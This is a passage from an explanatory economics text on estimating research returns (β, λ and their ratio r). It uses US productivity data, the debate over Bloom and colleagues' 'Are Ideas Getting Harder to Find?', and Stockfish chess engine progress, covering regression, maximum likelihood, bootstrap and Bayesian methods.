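Suppose research input grows by exactly 6% a year and technology by exactly 3%. For a given growth rate of input, the steady growth rate of technology depends only on the ratio r = λ/β. We can therefore infer that r is 0.5, but not the values of λ and β, because λ = 0.5 and β = 1 fit these figures as well as λ = 1 and β = 2. If a research team doubled in size overnight, we could estimate λ from the change in its rate of progress before the level of technology, A, had time to change.

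Real series are never perfectly smooth, so the practical question is how closely log A and log I move together. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated exponent is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be with no correlation. Equivalently, n observations carry about as much information on each exponent as n(1 − ρ²) observations of uncorrelated series. For 67 observations, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | 1 − ρ² | Equivalent number of uncorrelated observations | Increase in standard errors |
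|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50 | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 13 | 2.3 times |
| 0.974 | 0.051 | 3.4 | 4.4 times |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 1.3 | 7.1 times |

Bloom and colleagues have 67 yearly values each for US TFP and research input, from 1948 to 2014, and Erdil and colleagues find a correlation of 0.974 between the two series. For estimating β and λ separately, those 67 years provide only about as much information as three years in which the series were uncorrelated. A more advanced statistical method cannot fix this, because the problem is in the data. Another fifty years of the same smooth trends would not help much either, but sudden changes in funding or staffing would help far more.

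Economists therefore often assume a value for λ. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their benchmark, partly because there is no consensus on a better value, and show that their main results also hold with 3/4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adopts 3/4 for the whole economy, which lowers its estimate of β to 2.4. The data mainly determine the ratio of the two exponents, so r hardly changes. But the assumption matters for predicting the effects of a sudden surge in research. Multiplying the number of researchers by ten makes progress ten times as fast at first if λ = 1, but only 5.6 times as fast if λ = 3/4.

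The earlier regressions that Besiroglu and colleagues list give estimates of λ from 0.10 to 0.85 and of φ, which equals 1 − β, from 0.02 to 1.44. The corresponding values of β run from 0.98 to −0.44, so the results differ even on whether ideas get harder to find. The studies cover different countries and periods, so collinearity (overlap between explanatory variables) is only one possible reason for the spread.

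### Drift, diffusion and jumps

The Jones law describes a smooth path, but real technology advances unevenly. Maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation both need an explicit description of this randomness, which statisticians build from three parts. Drift is the average movement over time, diffusion is the accumulation of many small random steps, and a jump is a sudden large change. The chess engine Stockfish had such a jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions.

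Drift and diffusion together follow the equation

dX = μ dt + σ dW

where μ is the average change per year, σ sets the size of the random steps and dW is a random step whose variance equals the length of time it covers. Drift adds up in proportion to time, while the typical random deviation grows only with its square root. If μ and σ are both 5, the expected change after one year is 5, with a typical deviation of 5. After 100 years the expected change is 500 and the typical deviation is 50. A long series therefore shows the trend much more clearly than a short one.

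Adding jumps gives a Lévy process, a more general type of random process. Erdil and colleagues use a family of these processes in which large changes are much more common than under a bell curve. For software, they allow only upward jumps. Without jumps, a single breakthrough has to be modelled as a long run of lucky small steps or as evidence of faster drift, and either can distort the estimates of β and λ.

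Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains the advantage of random processes over ordinary curve fitting. Fitting a curve by least squares usually means treating each deviation from it as a separate error with no effect on later years. In a random process, a shock changes everything that follows, so an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel leaves output lower for centuries. Random processes also handle uneven gaps between measurements, which range from nine to 5,000 years in Roodman's series for world output since 10,000 BCE.

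Such a model can also simulate alternative histories to compare with the real one. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account of the same work, reports that the actual series lies mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. A stricter test forecasts each value using only the data before it. In that test, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, so the model did not predict the industrial revolution. The fitted model also predicts that world output will become infinite, in a median year of 2047, so a close fit to the past does not make a model safe to extrapolate.

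### Adding randomness to the Jones law

Randomness can be added to the Jones law in several ways. In one version, each unit of research has its own independent luck. In another, all researchers have the same luck at any given moment, as might happen if they all depend on one new technique. If λ = 1 and a team grows from 100 people to 400, the expected yearly gain in A^β quadruples in both versions. With small random steps and no jumps, the typical deviation from that expected gain doubles if luck is independent and quadruples if it is shared.

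Whether luck is separate or shared affects the estimates because a statistical fit gives less weight to observations assumed to be noisier. Suppose the team of 400 has a disappointing year. If luck is separate, chance is unlikely to produce such a large shortfall, so the fit will tend to lower λ or raise β to account for it. If luck is shared, the shortfall may be due to chance. Erdil and colleagues report that the choice between these assumptions substantially changes their estimates of β, λ and r.

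In a further version, A^(−β) I^λ sets the speed of research, and the noise depends on that speed:

dA/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

If ideas become four times as hard to find and research input stays the same, average growth falls to a quarter of its former rate, but random fluctuations only halve. Luck therefore matters more relative to the trend in a mature field. Erdil and colleagues use this basic model in their case studies, with jumps added for chess.

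The equation also helps keep A^β positive. In the version with separate luck, a run of bad luck could push A^β below zero, where A has no meaning. Forbidding any decline would prevent this, but the model could then not fit a series that sometimes falls, such as TFP. Roodman noted that substituting X = A^β turns an equation of this kind into a Feller diffusion, a process whose random steps shrink as X approaches zero. If β is below 1, θ must also exceed σ²(1 − β)/2 to keep X positive. The probability distribution of a Feller diffusion has an exact formula even when measurements are decades apart, which makes it useful for fields with little data.

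### Maximum likelihood

For any values of the parameters, a stochastic Jones law gives a probability density for each measurement of A, based on the previous measurement and the research input in between. Multiplying these densities together gives the likelihood:

L = f(A₂ given A₁) × f(A₃ given A₂) × … × f(Aₙ given Aₙ₋₁)

The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of parameter values that makes the likelihood, L, as large as possible. Suppose two candidate sets predict yearly growth of 4% and 8%, each with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and actual growth is 5%. The observation is 2.7 times as likely under the 4% prediction as under the 8% prediction. After ten years of 5% growth, the ratio is about 22,000.

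This method makes better use of the data than regression and can handle years in which A falls. It needs enough observations to estimate the noise as well as β, λ and θ. Because β and λ also affect the size of the fluctuations in the equation for dA/A, choosing the wrong form of noise can make the estimates wrong however long the series is. Erdil and colleagues therefore suggest that regression may be preferable when the right model is very uncertain.

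A likelihood ratio test can show whether the research input helps to explain progress at all. The researcher fits the model twice, once with λ free and once with λ = 0, and compares the maximum likelihoods:

D = 2 (ln L_free − ln L_0)

The free model can never fit worse, because λ = 0 is one of the values it allows. In large samples, if research input has no effect, D exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. An improvement of 1 in ln L gives a D of 2 and a p-value of 0.16, which is weak evidence. An improvement of 4 gives a p-value of 0.005. On this test, the input has a statistically significant effect for chess but not for US TFP. Failing to reject λ = 0 does not prove that research has no effect, especially when the two series move as closely together as they do in the US data.

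Erdil and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty of their estimates. In the usual bootstrap, a computer draws periods at random from the real data until the sample is as large as the original, so some periods appear several times and others not at all. It then refits the model to this sample. Erdil and colleagues run 100 such fits and use the standard deviation of the resulting estimates of β as the standard error of their estimate.

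The standard deviation of the bootstrap estimates of r can be useless. Because r is λ divided by β, a few fits with β near zero can dominate the standard deviation. If λ is 1, r is 2 when β is 0.5 and 100 when β is 0.01. Another bootstrap run may draw an even smaller β and give a completely different standard deviation. The median and percentiles are more reliable because a few extreme values barely affect them.

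### Bayesian estimation from one growth rate

For many technologies, the only available measure of progress is an average growth rate over ten or twenty years. That is one observation, and the stochastic Jones law has four parameters: β, λ, θ and σ. Maximum likelihood has no unique answer in this case. Bayesian estimation starts instead from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the researcher believes before seeing the data, and updates it:

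posterior probability ∝ likelihood × prior probability

The result is a probability for every combination of parameters. A computer approximates these probabilities by drawing thousands of combinations in proportion to their posterior probability.

For β and λ, Erdil and colleagues use half-Cauchy priors, with density

p(x) = 2 / (π (1 + x²)) for x > 0

This distribution has a median of 1, and 90% of it lies between 0.08 and 12.7. Its long tail allows for surprising results, with a 0.6% chance of a value above 100. It is symmetric between x and 1/x, so a value above 10 is as likely as one below 0.1. Erdil and colleagues prefer such a vague prior because a researcher who already knows the data may otherwise build them into the prior and count them twice.

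If β and λ are independent, the implied prior for r = λ/β is

p(r) = (4/π²) × ln r / (r² − 1)

Its median is also 1, and its 90% interval runs from 0.027 to 37.5, so the upper end is about 1,400 times the lower end. After one observation, the interval becomes much narrower. In the four software fields to which Erdil and colleagues apply the method, the upper end of the 90% credible interval (the range that contains r with 90% probability, given the prior, the model and the data) is 3 to 13 times the lower end.

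This precision is surprising, because one growth rate is compatible with very different values of r. Suppose that over ten years research input grows by 20% a year and software efficiency by 30%. If λ = 1 and there is no noise, the exact solution gives the following combinations:

| Growth rate of A at the start | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 30% a year | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 10% a year | 0.04 | 24 |

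All three rows fit the observation perfectly. If efficiency was at least doubling each year at the start, progress must have slowed sharply, so r is low. A starting growth rate of 10% a year would instead mean that progress accelerated and r is very high. To choose between the rows, the researcher needs a belief about the starting rate.

That belief enters through the prior for θ. Unlike β and λ, θ has units, so "θ is about 1" has no meaning until the researcher chooses units for A, I and time. Erdil and colleagues set A and I to 1 at the start and use 1/(r g_I) as the unit of time, which makes r g_I the typical starting growth rate of A. This is also the steady-growth rate, so their prior favours balanced growth. In the example, r = 0.1 would suggest a starting rate of about 2% a year, and r = 10 would suggest about 200%. Neither fits the observed 30% well, so most of the probability moves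 towards r = 1.5.

Using a fixed unit of time would bias the estimate of r. With a unit of one year, the typical starting growth rate would be 100% a year in every field, so growth of 30% a year would suggest diminishing returns. With a unit of ten years, the typical starting rate would be 10% a year, and the same growth would suggest a high r. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their own choice has a large effect on the result. They justify it on the grounds that technology and research effort have both grown exponentially in many fields.

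The justification is reasonable, but it means that the Bayesian estimates share the central assumption of the growth-ratio method, so the two results do not independently confirm each other. In all four fields, the posterior median is 1% to 29% below the growth ratio. The main reason to prefer Bayesian estimation is that it gives an explicit range of uncertainty. But that range depends on the Jones law and the chosen noise being correct, and Epoch AI notes that the model's fit cannot be tested with a single data point.

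### When effort follows promise

Researchers choose where to work, and they may choose fields where progress looks easy. A correlation between effort and progress may therefore partly reflect the effect of progress, or expected progress, on effort. Economists call this problem endogeneity, and we have not accounted for it so far.

Suppose the true λ is 0.5. A new technique makes everyone in a field 20% more productive, and the excitement attracts 20% more researchers. The extra researchers alone would speed up progress by about 10%, but together with the technique they speed it up by 31%. An analyst who cannot observe the technique would conclude that λ is 1.5. Conversely, if managers add 20% more staff after productivity falls by a sixth, progress slows by about 9%, and an analyst who cannot observe the fall would conclude that λ is −0.5.

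Research effort can also respond to demand. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research on computer chips grew so fast because chips have so many uses, which made further improvement worthwhile even as it became harder. This is less of a problem for estimating λ. If demand affects progress only by attracting researchers, it provides the independent variation in effort needed for the estimate.

Economists look for such variation with an instrument, a variable that affects progress only through the research input. For a chess engine, a volunteer's donation of thousands of computers might serve if it was made for private reasons and not because the engine had just made a breakthrough. For a whole economy, a banking crisis that forces a government to cut its science budget would not work, because the crisis also lowers productivity directly by closing factories. Erdil and colleagues could not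 find an instrument with enough data that was clearly more credible than assuming that effort is independent. They consider this a serious problem mainly for their chess result, which a correction could overturn. For US TFP, the effect of research input is not statistically significant even without a correction, and instruments usually make estimates less precise.

Endogeneity can also distort the output measure. To estimate software progress in language models, researchers often compare models from different years that used different amounts of data and compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that AI companies choose these amounts after seeing how good their algorithms are. If companies with better algorithms also use more data, the analysis attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and understates software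 progress. It overstates progress if better algorithms let companies use less data.

Whitfill simulated the error using the dates and data sizes of real models and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The growth-ratio estimate of r would be wrong in the same proportion, at 0.37 or 2.1 times its true value. Whitfill cautions that these figures depend heavily on how much algorithm quality varies between companies, which nobody has measured. Whitfill also does not know whether the correlation is positive or negative.

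A related problem arises when a second input grows alongside the number of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that existing estimates for AI come from a period when compute was growing rapidly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have needed that compute. Suppose researchers and compute matter equally, and that researchers grow by 20% a year, compute by 60% and software efficiency by 40%. The growth ratio based on researchers alone is 40/20, or 2, but if compute stopped growing, each 1% increase in researchers would eventually raise efficiency by only 0.5%.

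Experiments could separate these causes. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each makes. Randomisation would prevent larger budgets from systematically going to more promising work. However, a method that works in small models may fail in large ones, and testing it at the frontier takes as much compute as training a frontier model.

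## Productivity in the United States economy

Economists cannot randomly assign research budgets to a whole economy, so they estimate r for the United States from historical data. The best-known estimate comes from Bloom and colleagues (working paper 2017, final version 2020). They concluded that, contrary to Romer's equation, a constant number of researchers cannot keep productivity growing at a constant percentage rate, either in the economy as a whole or in almost any of the technologies they examined.

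### Research effort and TFP since the 1930s

Bloom and colleagues used average TFP growth in each decade as their output measure. They took the figures for the 1930s and 1940s from a series by the economist Robert Gordon, and those from 1950 onward from official statistics for private business. The official statistics treat research as a form of capital and subtract its contribution from TFP. Bloom and colleagues added that contribution back because the measure would otherwise leave out part of the growth that research produces.

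Research effort is measured as investment in intellectual property divided by graduates' earnings. The earnings data begin in 1939, so for earlier years in the 1930s the researchers assumed that graduates' pay had moved in line with GDP per person. Dividing by earnings instead of consumer prices matters because wages rise with productivity, so a team of fixed size costs more each year even after allowing for inflation. Adjusting only for prices would have made effort seem to grow, and research productivity seem to fall, even if the same team had produced the same growth every year.

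Between the 1930s and 2000–2014, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth slowed by a factor of a little under two. Research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. It recovered slightly in the 1990s, when TFP growth rose faster than effort, but then resumed its decline.

With λ set to 1, the working paper put β at 3.4 and the published version put it at about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. At that value, an economy that always had twice as many researchers would eventually be 25% more productive. Bloom and colleagues also express the result as research productivity halving about every 13 years, which means the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

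### Moore's law

The aggregate figures could not rule out the theory of Young and others that research on each product stays as productive as ever while the number of products grows. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual technologies, beginning with computer chips, where Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of semiconductor researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then dividing the total by graduates' earnings. This number rose more than 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density kept growing by about 35% a year. Doubling the density therefore took over 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

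Some of this research had little to do with transistor density. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% in 2010, so the researchers repeated the calculation with other ways of counting the research. The last column of the table gives the growth-ratio estimate of r for each count.

| Research counted | Increase, 1971–2014 | Annual growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 times | 6.8% | 5.1 |
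| Weighted by each firm's share of semiconductor patents | 8 times | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Broad count, with half weight for conglomerates and memory-chip makers | 26 times | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347 times | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Research effort rises steeply by every measure, so the decline in research productivity is robust, but r ranges from 2.6 to 7.3. The Intel figure is the least informative because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so much of the later growth in its research reflects its rising share of the industry.

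On all these counts, r is far higher for chips than for the whole economy, even though research productivity fell faster in chips. Chip density grew more than 20 times as fast as TFP, so the industry moved much further through its supply of ideas in the same number of years. Borrowing ideas from other industries is unlikely to explain the decline in chip research productivity. Bloom and colleagues point out that borrowed ideas make chip research look more productive, so they could produce a false decline only if firms had borrowed more in the early years.

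### Crops, medicine and listed firms

US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research on better seeds rose 6-fold for wheat, 11-fold for cotton and 23-fold for corn and soybeans. Including research on crop protection, such as pesticides, reduces these increases to between 1.7-fold and 7.3-fold. On this broader measure, research productivity rose only for cotton, by 1.3% a year.

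Pharmaceutical research rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved per unit of research fell to about a fifth of its 1970 level. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues measured output as the years of life saved by falling death rates and input as the number of scientific publications. Years saved per publication fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006, but years saved per publication on a clinical trial fell by a factor of 4.8. Both measures rose until the mid-1980s, so in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. These cases give no value for β, because counts of drugs and years of life are not percentage growth rates.

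The last case is a sample of publicly traded US firms since 1980. Among firms with data for three decades, sales growth per unit of research effort fell by about 11% a year. The main analysis leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but including them, with growth set to 1%, gives a similar result. Sales are a weak measure of ideas, though, because a firm can also grow by taking customers from its rivals.

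### Estimates from yearly data

Erdil and colleagues re-estimated r for the whole economy from yearly figures for 1948 to 2014. TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the growth ratio is 0.27. This is lower than the 0.32 for the whole period since the 1930s, partly because research input grew faster after 1948. They then used maximum likelihood to fit a stochastic Jones law without jumps.

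| Estimate | β | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, published version | 3.1 | 1 (assumed) | 0.32 |
| Growth ratio, 1948–2014 | none | none | 0.27 |
| Maximum likelihood (standard errors in brackets) | 5.42 (2.51) | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.245 |
| Bootstrap median, given λ above zero | none | none | 0.251 (0.056) |

The values of r are close together, but β and λ are very uncertain, as expected when the two series move so closely together. Six of the 100 bootstrap fits gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. Removing those six reduces the standard error of r from a meaningless 17.4 to 0.056. Removing them is reasonable if one already believes that research helps, but the smaller standard error then depends on that belief.

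The likelihood ratio test of λ = 0 gives a p-value of 0.13, so at the usual 5% threshold the data do not establish that this measure of research input affects TFP. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks a growing number of researchers drove US productivity growth must have independent reasons for thinking so.

The test gives weak evidence that research had an effect. A p-value of 0.13 means that the best-fitting model with research makes the data about three times as likely as the best one without it. Two standard errors either side of the estimate of λ give a range from about −0.3 to 3, so the data are compatible with no effect, with the λ of 1 that Bloom and colleagues assume, and with a much larger effect.

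Research effort rose about 30-fold over these years. If λ is zero, this increase had no effect on TFP. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, it offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Both accounts can fit the past, but their forecasts differ. If research effort stopped growing while TFP was growing by 1.4% a year, TFP growth would be unaffected under the first account but would fall to about 0.6% within 30 years under the second.

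The test is also weaker because the fitted model links TFP growth in each year to research in the same year, but a new idea may take many years to spread through the economy. Recessions add further noise.

### Disputes over ideas, researchers and TFP

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), argued that neither the case studies nor the aggregate data support Bloom et al's conclusion. They objected that the result depends on how an idea is defined. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also found the definition inconsistent. Crop yields and life expectancy both rose roughly in a straight line, but Bloom et al measure crop ideas by percentage growth and medical ideas by years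 of life.

In a reply that Guzey and colleagues published alongside their essay, Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit and restate their claim as one about exponential growth. They add that if ever more research produces only linear growth, exponential growth must be getting harder to achieve.

This reply is convincing for the purpose of estimating r, because the Jones law defines β in terms of percentage growth and the critics accept that the form of an idea does not affect whether a constant team can sustain exponential growth. Their objection applies more strongly to the paper's title and to comparisons between the medical cases and the others.

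The critics also observe that US TFP has grown linearly since 1950. Under the Jones law, linear growth would imply a β of 1 if research effort were constant. But US research effort rose steeply, so β must be above 1 if λ is above zero. This strengthens the case that percentage growth is getting harder to achieve.

A second objection concerns the number of researchers behind Moore's law. Guzey and colleagues start from the patent-weighted estimate of an eightfold increase. They halve it to 4, on the assumption that half of semiconductor research now concerns sensors, power supplies and other chips for which density matters little. They then divide by 4 for a supposed loss of talent to software companies, and by 2 for the bureaucracy of ageing firms. With these adjustments, the required effort falls by half instead of rising 18-fold. They present this as a hypothetical exercise and do not believe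 that the required number of researchers stayed constant. The economists ask in their reply whether anyone believes that it did.

There is good reason to exclude some of the research, because the baseline includes the equivalent of 102,000 researchers in 2014 at Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but leave the manufacturing to other companies. If effort rose only fourfold, it grew by 3.2% a year and r for chips is about 11. The adjustments for talent and bureaucracy are guesses. The adjustment for bureaucracy also changes only the explanation for the fall in research productivity, because a firm that has become worse at research does get less from each researcher.

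Dividing spending by wages adjusts for differences in talent only if pay reflects them, which Guzey and colleagues doubt. In 1956, the best-paid researcher at the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, earned only five times as much as the worst-paid, but the value of researchers' work can differ by far more. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers in the whole economy fell by about 1.2% a year. Subtracting this decline from the growth of research input gives an idea of the possible error, raising the growth-ratio estimate of r from 0.27 to 0.36.

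Guzey and colleagues point out that weeds and pests evolve resistance, so some research only prevents crop yields from falling. The Jones law has no term for such losses, so an estimate based on yields can understate the number of new ideas, especially if resistance has become a bigger problem over time.

Their criticism of TFP is harder to answer. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16%. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its GDP per person had doubled. Free products can even reduce measured output, as when Wikipedia displaced paid encyclopedias. The economists do not address these examples in their reply, but they argue in their paper that reasonable corrections to TFP would not change the basic result.

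A rough calculation supports the paper on this point. Research input grew by 5.15% a year, so for r to reach 1, true productivity would have had to grow at the same rate, nearly four times the measured one. Guzey and colleagues suggest that many professionals would give up half of a $200,000 salary to keep the internet, which would mean it had doubled their effective income. If it had done so for everyone over 30 years, it would have added about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, and r would be about 0.72 for those years. Using TFP may therefore understate r by a factor of two or more, but the error would have to be even larger to bring r above 1.

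### Rising returns within firms

Two studies of confidential US Census data, both first released in 2025, appear to contradict Bloom and colleagues more directly. *The Rising Returns to R&D* found that manufacturers' TFP became more responsive to their own research. This responsiveness, or elasticity, resembles r, because under the Jones law, A is proportional in the long run to research effort raised to the power r. If firms' gains simply added up, a rising elasticity would suggest that r had risen too.

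But firms' gains can't just be added up if some come at rivals' expense. Suppose that 10% more research raises a firm's own TFP by 1% and lowers its rivals' TFP by 0.7%, because their products become outdated and sell for less. If every firm does 10% more research, TFP rises by only 0.3%. If the effect on a firm's own TFP doubled to 2% but the loss to rivals grew to 1.7%, the gain to the economy would still be 0.3%.

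*The Rising Returns to R&D* reports that research becomes obsolete faster than before. This also slows the build-up of a firm's stock of useful research. For example, a firm that spends $10 million a year on research and loses 15% of its stock each year ends up with a stock of $67 million. If it loses 30% a year, the stock settles at $33 million. The firm would then have to spend twice as much to maintain a stock of $67 million, even if each dollar of that stock raises its TFP by more than before.

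This offers a different explanation for the decline in aggregate research productivity, but the decline could still be real. The explanation is also incomplete, because an idea that no longer earns money for its inventor may still be useful to other firms. Faster obsolescence for individual firms therefore does not necessarily mean slower progress for the economy.

### Patents and growth

Fort and colleagues, who first released their study in April 2025 and revised it in May 2026, find the same basic pattern. In their data, US research spending has tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. They divide the path from research to growth into two steps. For the first step, from research to ideas, they find that firms patent more when they spend more on research. This is some independent evidence that λ is above zero, although patents are only a proxy for ideas,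 and they caution that their estimates are not causal.

For the second step, from ideas to growth, Fort and colleagues compared growth in each firm's patent stock with growth in its sales per worker over five years. Sales per worker tended to grow faster at firms whose patent stocks grew faster, and this link was strongest in the most recent years. If the typical patent had become worthless, the link should have weakened. Instead, the part of firms' growth that their own patents do not explain declined, particularly after 2002.

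These data cover more of the economy than the two other firm-level samples. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than half in the 1970s to less than a third in the 2010s, and their share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%. Publicly traded firms, which Bloom and colleagues used, also account for a shrinking share. Among these firms, Fort and colleagues do find a fall in the plain count of patents per research dollar, but not in quality-adjusted counts.

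More patents per dollar and a β of 3.1 for TFP can both be correct. Suppose that N is the number of ideas so far and that A is proportional to N^σ, where σ (sigma) measures how strongly productivity responds to the stock of ideas. Substituting this into the Jones law with λ = 1 gives

dN/dt = c N^(1 − σβ) I

where c is a constant. As N grows, each researcher produces more new ideas per year if σβ is below 1. Porter and Stern's finding that doubling the patent stock raised TFP by about 10% implies a σ of about 0.14. With β at 3.1, σβ is about 0.43. Each doubling of N then makes researchers about 49% more productive at finding ideas, while the percentage growth in TFP per researcher falls by 26%. Ideas become easier to find, but each one adds a smaller percentage to productivity.

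The two groups still disagree about causes. Fort and colleagues object that the earlier paper assumes a fixed, one-to-one relationship between ideas and growth, so anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or a change in market structure, counts as a decline in research productivity. Asterisk's essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. In that case the aggregate r would still be low, because it includes the benefits that pass between firms.

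The slowdown in growth accounts for only a small part of the estimated fall in research productivity. According to the figures that Guzey and colleagues take from the original data files, TFP growth fell from 1.82% a year in the 1930s to 1.01% in 2000–2014. Even if forces unrelated to research caused the whole slowdown, and growth would otherwise have stayed at 1.82%, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold because effort rose. With λ = 1, β would then be about 2.4 instead of 3.1, and r would be 0.42 instead of 0.32.

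## Computer chess: the Stockfish engine

In the US productivity data, research and technology rise together so smoothly that it is hard to tell how much research contributes. Computer chess offers better data, so Epoch AI gives its chess estimate more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software. Chess engines, the programs that choose moves, have had the same task for decades, and anyone can measure progress by playing a new engine against an old one. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. It is open-source, so its code and development history are public.

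Developers test each proposed change to Stockfish by submitting a modified version of the engine to Fishtest, a server that distributes test games among volunteers' computers. According to the Stockfish documentation, each computer compiles the code, plays a batch of games and uploads the results. The server stops the test once the result is statistically significant.

In short test games, each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and long games allow six times as much. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's measurements, a change has an even chance of passing a test with short games if it makes the engine 0.24% faster, and a test with long games if it makes the engine 0.70% faster. Few other fields have such a detailed record of both effort and results.

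### Converting Elo into efficiency

The Elo system measures the gap in strength between two players as a number of points, D, which predicts the stronger player's average score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points predicts a score of 76%, according to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo. A lead of 99 points predicts 64%.

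To turn ratings into software efficiency, Erdil and colleagues ask how much faster the old version would have to run to play as well as the new one. They use the formula

A_new / A_old = exp(D / 142.987)

A gain of 99 Elo therefore counts as a doubling of efficiency, and a gain of 500 as a 33-fold increase.

The constant is based on three sets of long games in which Stockfish played slightly faster copies of itself. Speed advantages of 4%, 8% and 16% were worth 4.7, 12.2 and 20.9 points. If the rating gain is proportional to the logarithm of speed, the line that best fits these three results has a slope of 142.987. The Stockfish project gives each result an error of about 2.6 points, which makes the slope uncertain by about 10%. A bigger worry is that the experiment stopped at 16%, while the study applies the formula to a total gain of more than 200-fold.

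### The estimate of r

Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength. They measured research input by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day. They fitted the stochastic Jones law by maximum likelihood, allowing for sudden upward jumps.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

At these values, running twice as many tests speeds up progress by 31% at first, and doubling the engine's efficiency slows later progress by 28%. The range within two standard errors of r is about 0.5 to 1.1, which includes 1, the threshold above which self-improving software would accelerate in the simplest model.

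β and λ are much more precise than in the US data because the two chess series move together far less closely. The likelihood ratio test of λ = 0 gives a p-value of 0.004. The best model in which testing matters therefore makes the data about 60 times as likely as the best model in which it does not, compared with about three times for US productivity.

Erdil and colleagues also checked whether test counts help to predict new data. They fitted both models to the first 80% of the observations and compared their predictions for the remaining 20%. The model with a free λ did better by 2.79 nats (units of natural log-likelihood), which means it gave the later observations a probability about 16 times as high. With roughly 51 observations, the advantage averages only about 6% per observation. Erdil and colleagues consider the evidence weaker than they would like, partly because effort may also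 respond to progress.

### Why the growth ratio is 2.4

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the growth-ratio method gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the maximum likelihood estimate of 0.825. The ratio is reliable only near balanced growth, when efficiency grows at about the rate that growth in inputs can sustain. If r is 0.825, test growth of 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19%, so Stockfish was far from balanced growth.

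The exact solution of the Jones law shows how both figures can be right. Suppose the number of tests grows by a steady 23% a year for ten years, while efficiency grows by an average of 55% a year. With the estimated β and λ, efficiency would grow by about 165% a year at the start and about 30% a year at the end. Much of the progress would come from easy improvements in the early years, but if we used the growth ratio, we would attribute that progress to the increase in testing.

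Because λ is small, this imbalance lasts a long time. The growing term in A^β takes almost eight years to double.

### The neural network of 2020

Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with rules that experts had written by hand and tuned on Fishtest. Its developers then added NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates a position from basic inputs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions that the engine had searched to a moderate depth.

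An engine evaluates a huge number of positions during a game, so each evaluation must be quick. A typical move affects only part of the network's calculation, so NNUE updates that part instead of redoing the whole calculation. When the developers switched off this shortcut in a later version, the engine ran 46% slower and lost 68 Elo. *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of the method, reports that NNUE roughly halved the search speed even with the shortcut, but its better evaluations more than made up for this. Stockfish dropped the handwritten rules altogether in version 16.1.

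Stockfish's neural network, NNUE, gained more than 80 Elo in an early test, which converts to a 1.75-fold increase in efficiency. Version 12, the first release with NNUE, finished 174 points above version 11 in a tournament among versions 7 to 15, which converts to a 3.4-fold increase. The two previous releases had gained 57 and 32 points.

A single jump of this size, spread over ten years, adds about 12 percentage points to annual growth. Without it, efficiency would have grown by 43% a year, and the growth ratio would be 1.9 instead of 2.4.

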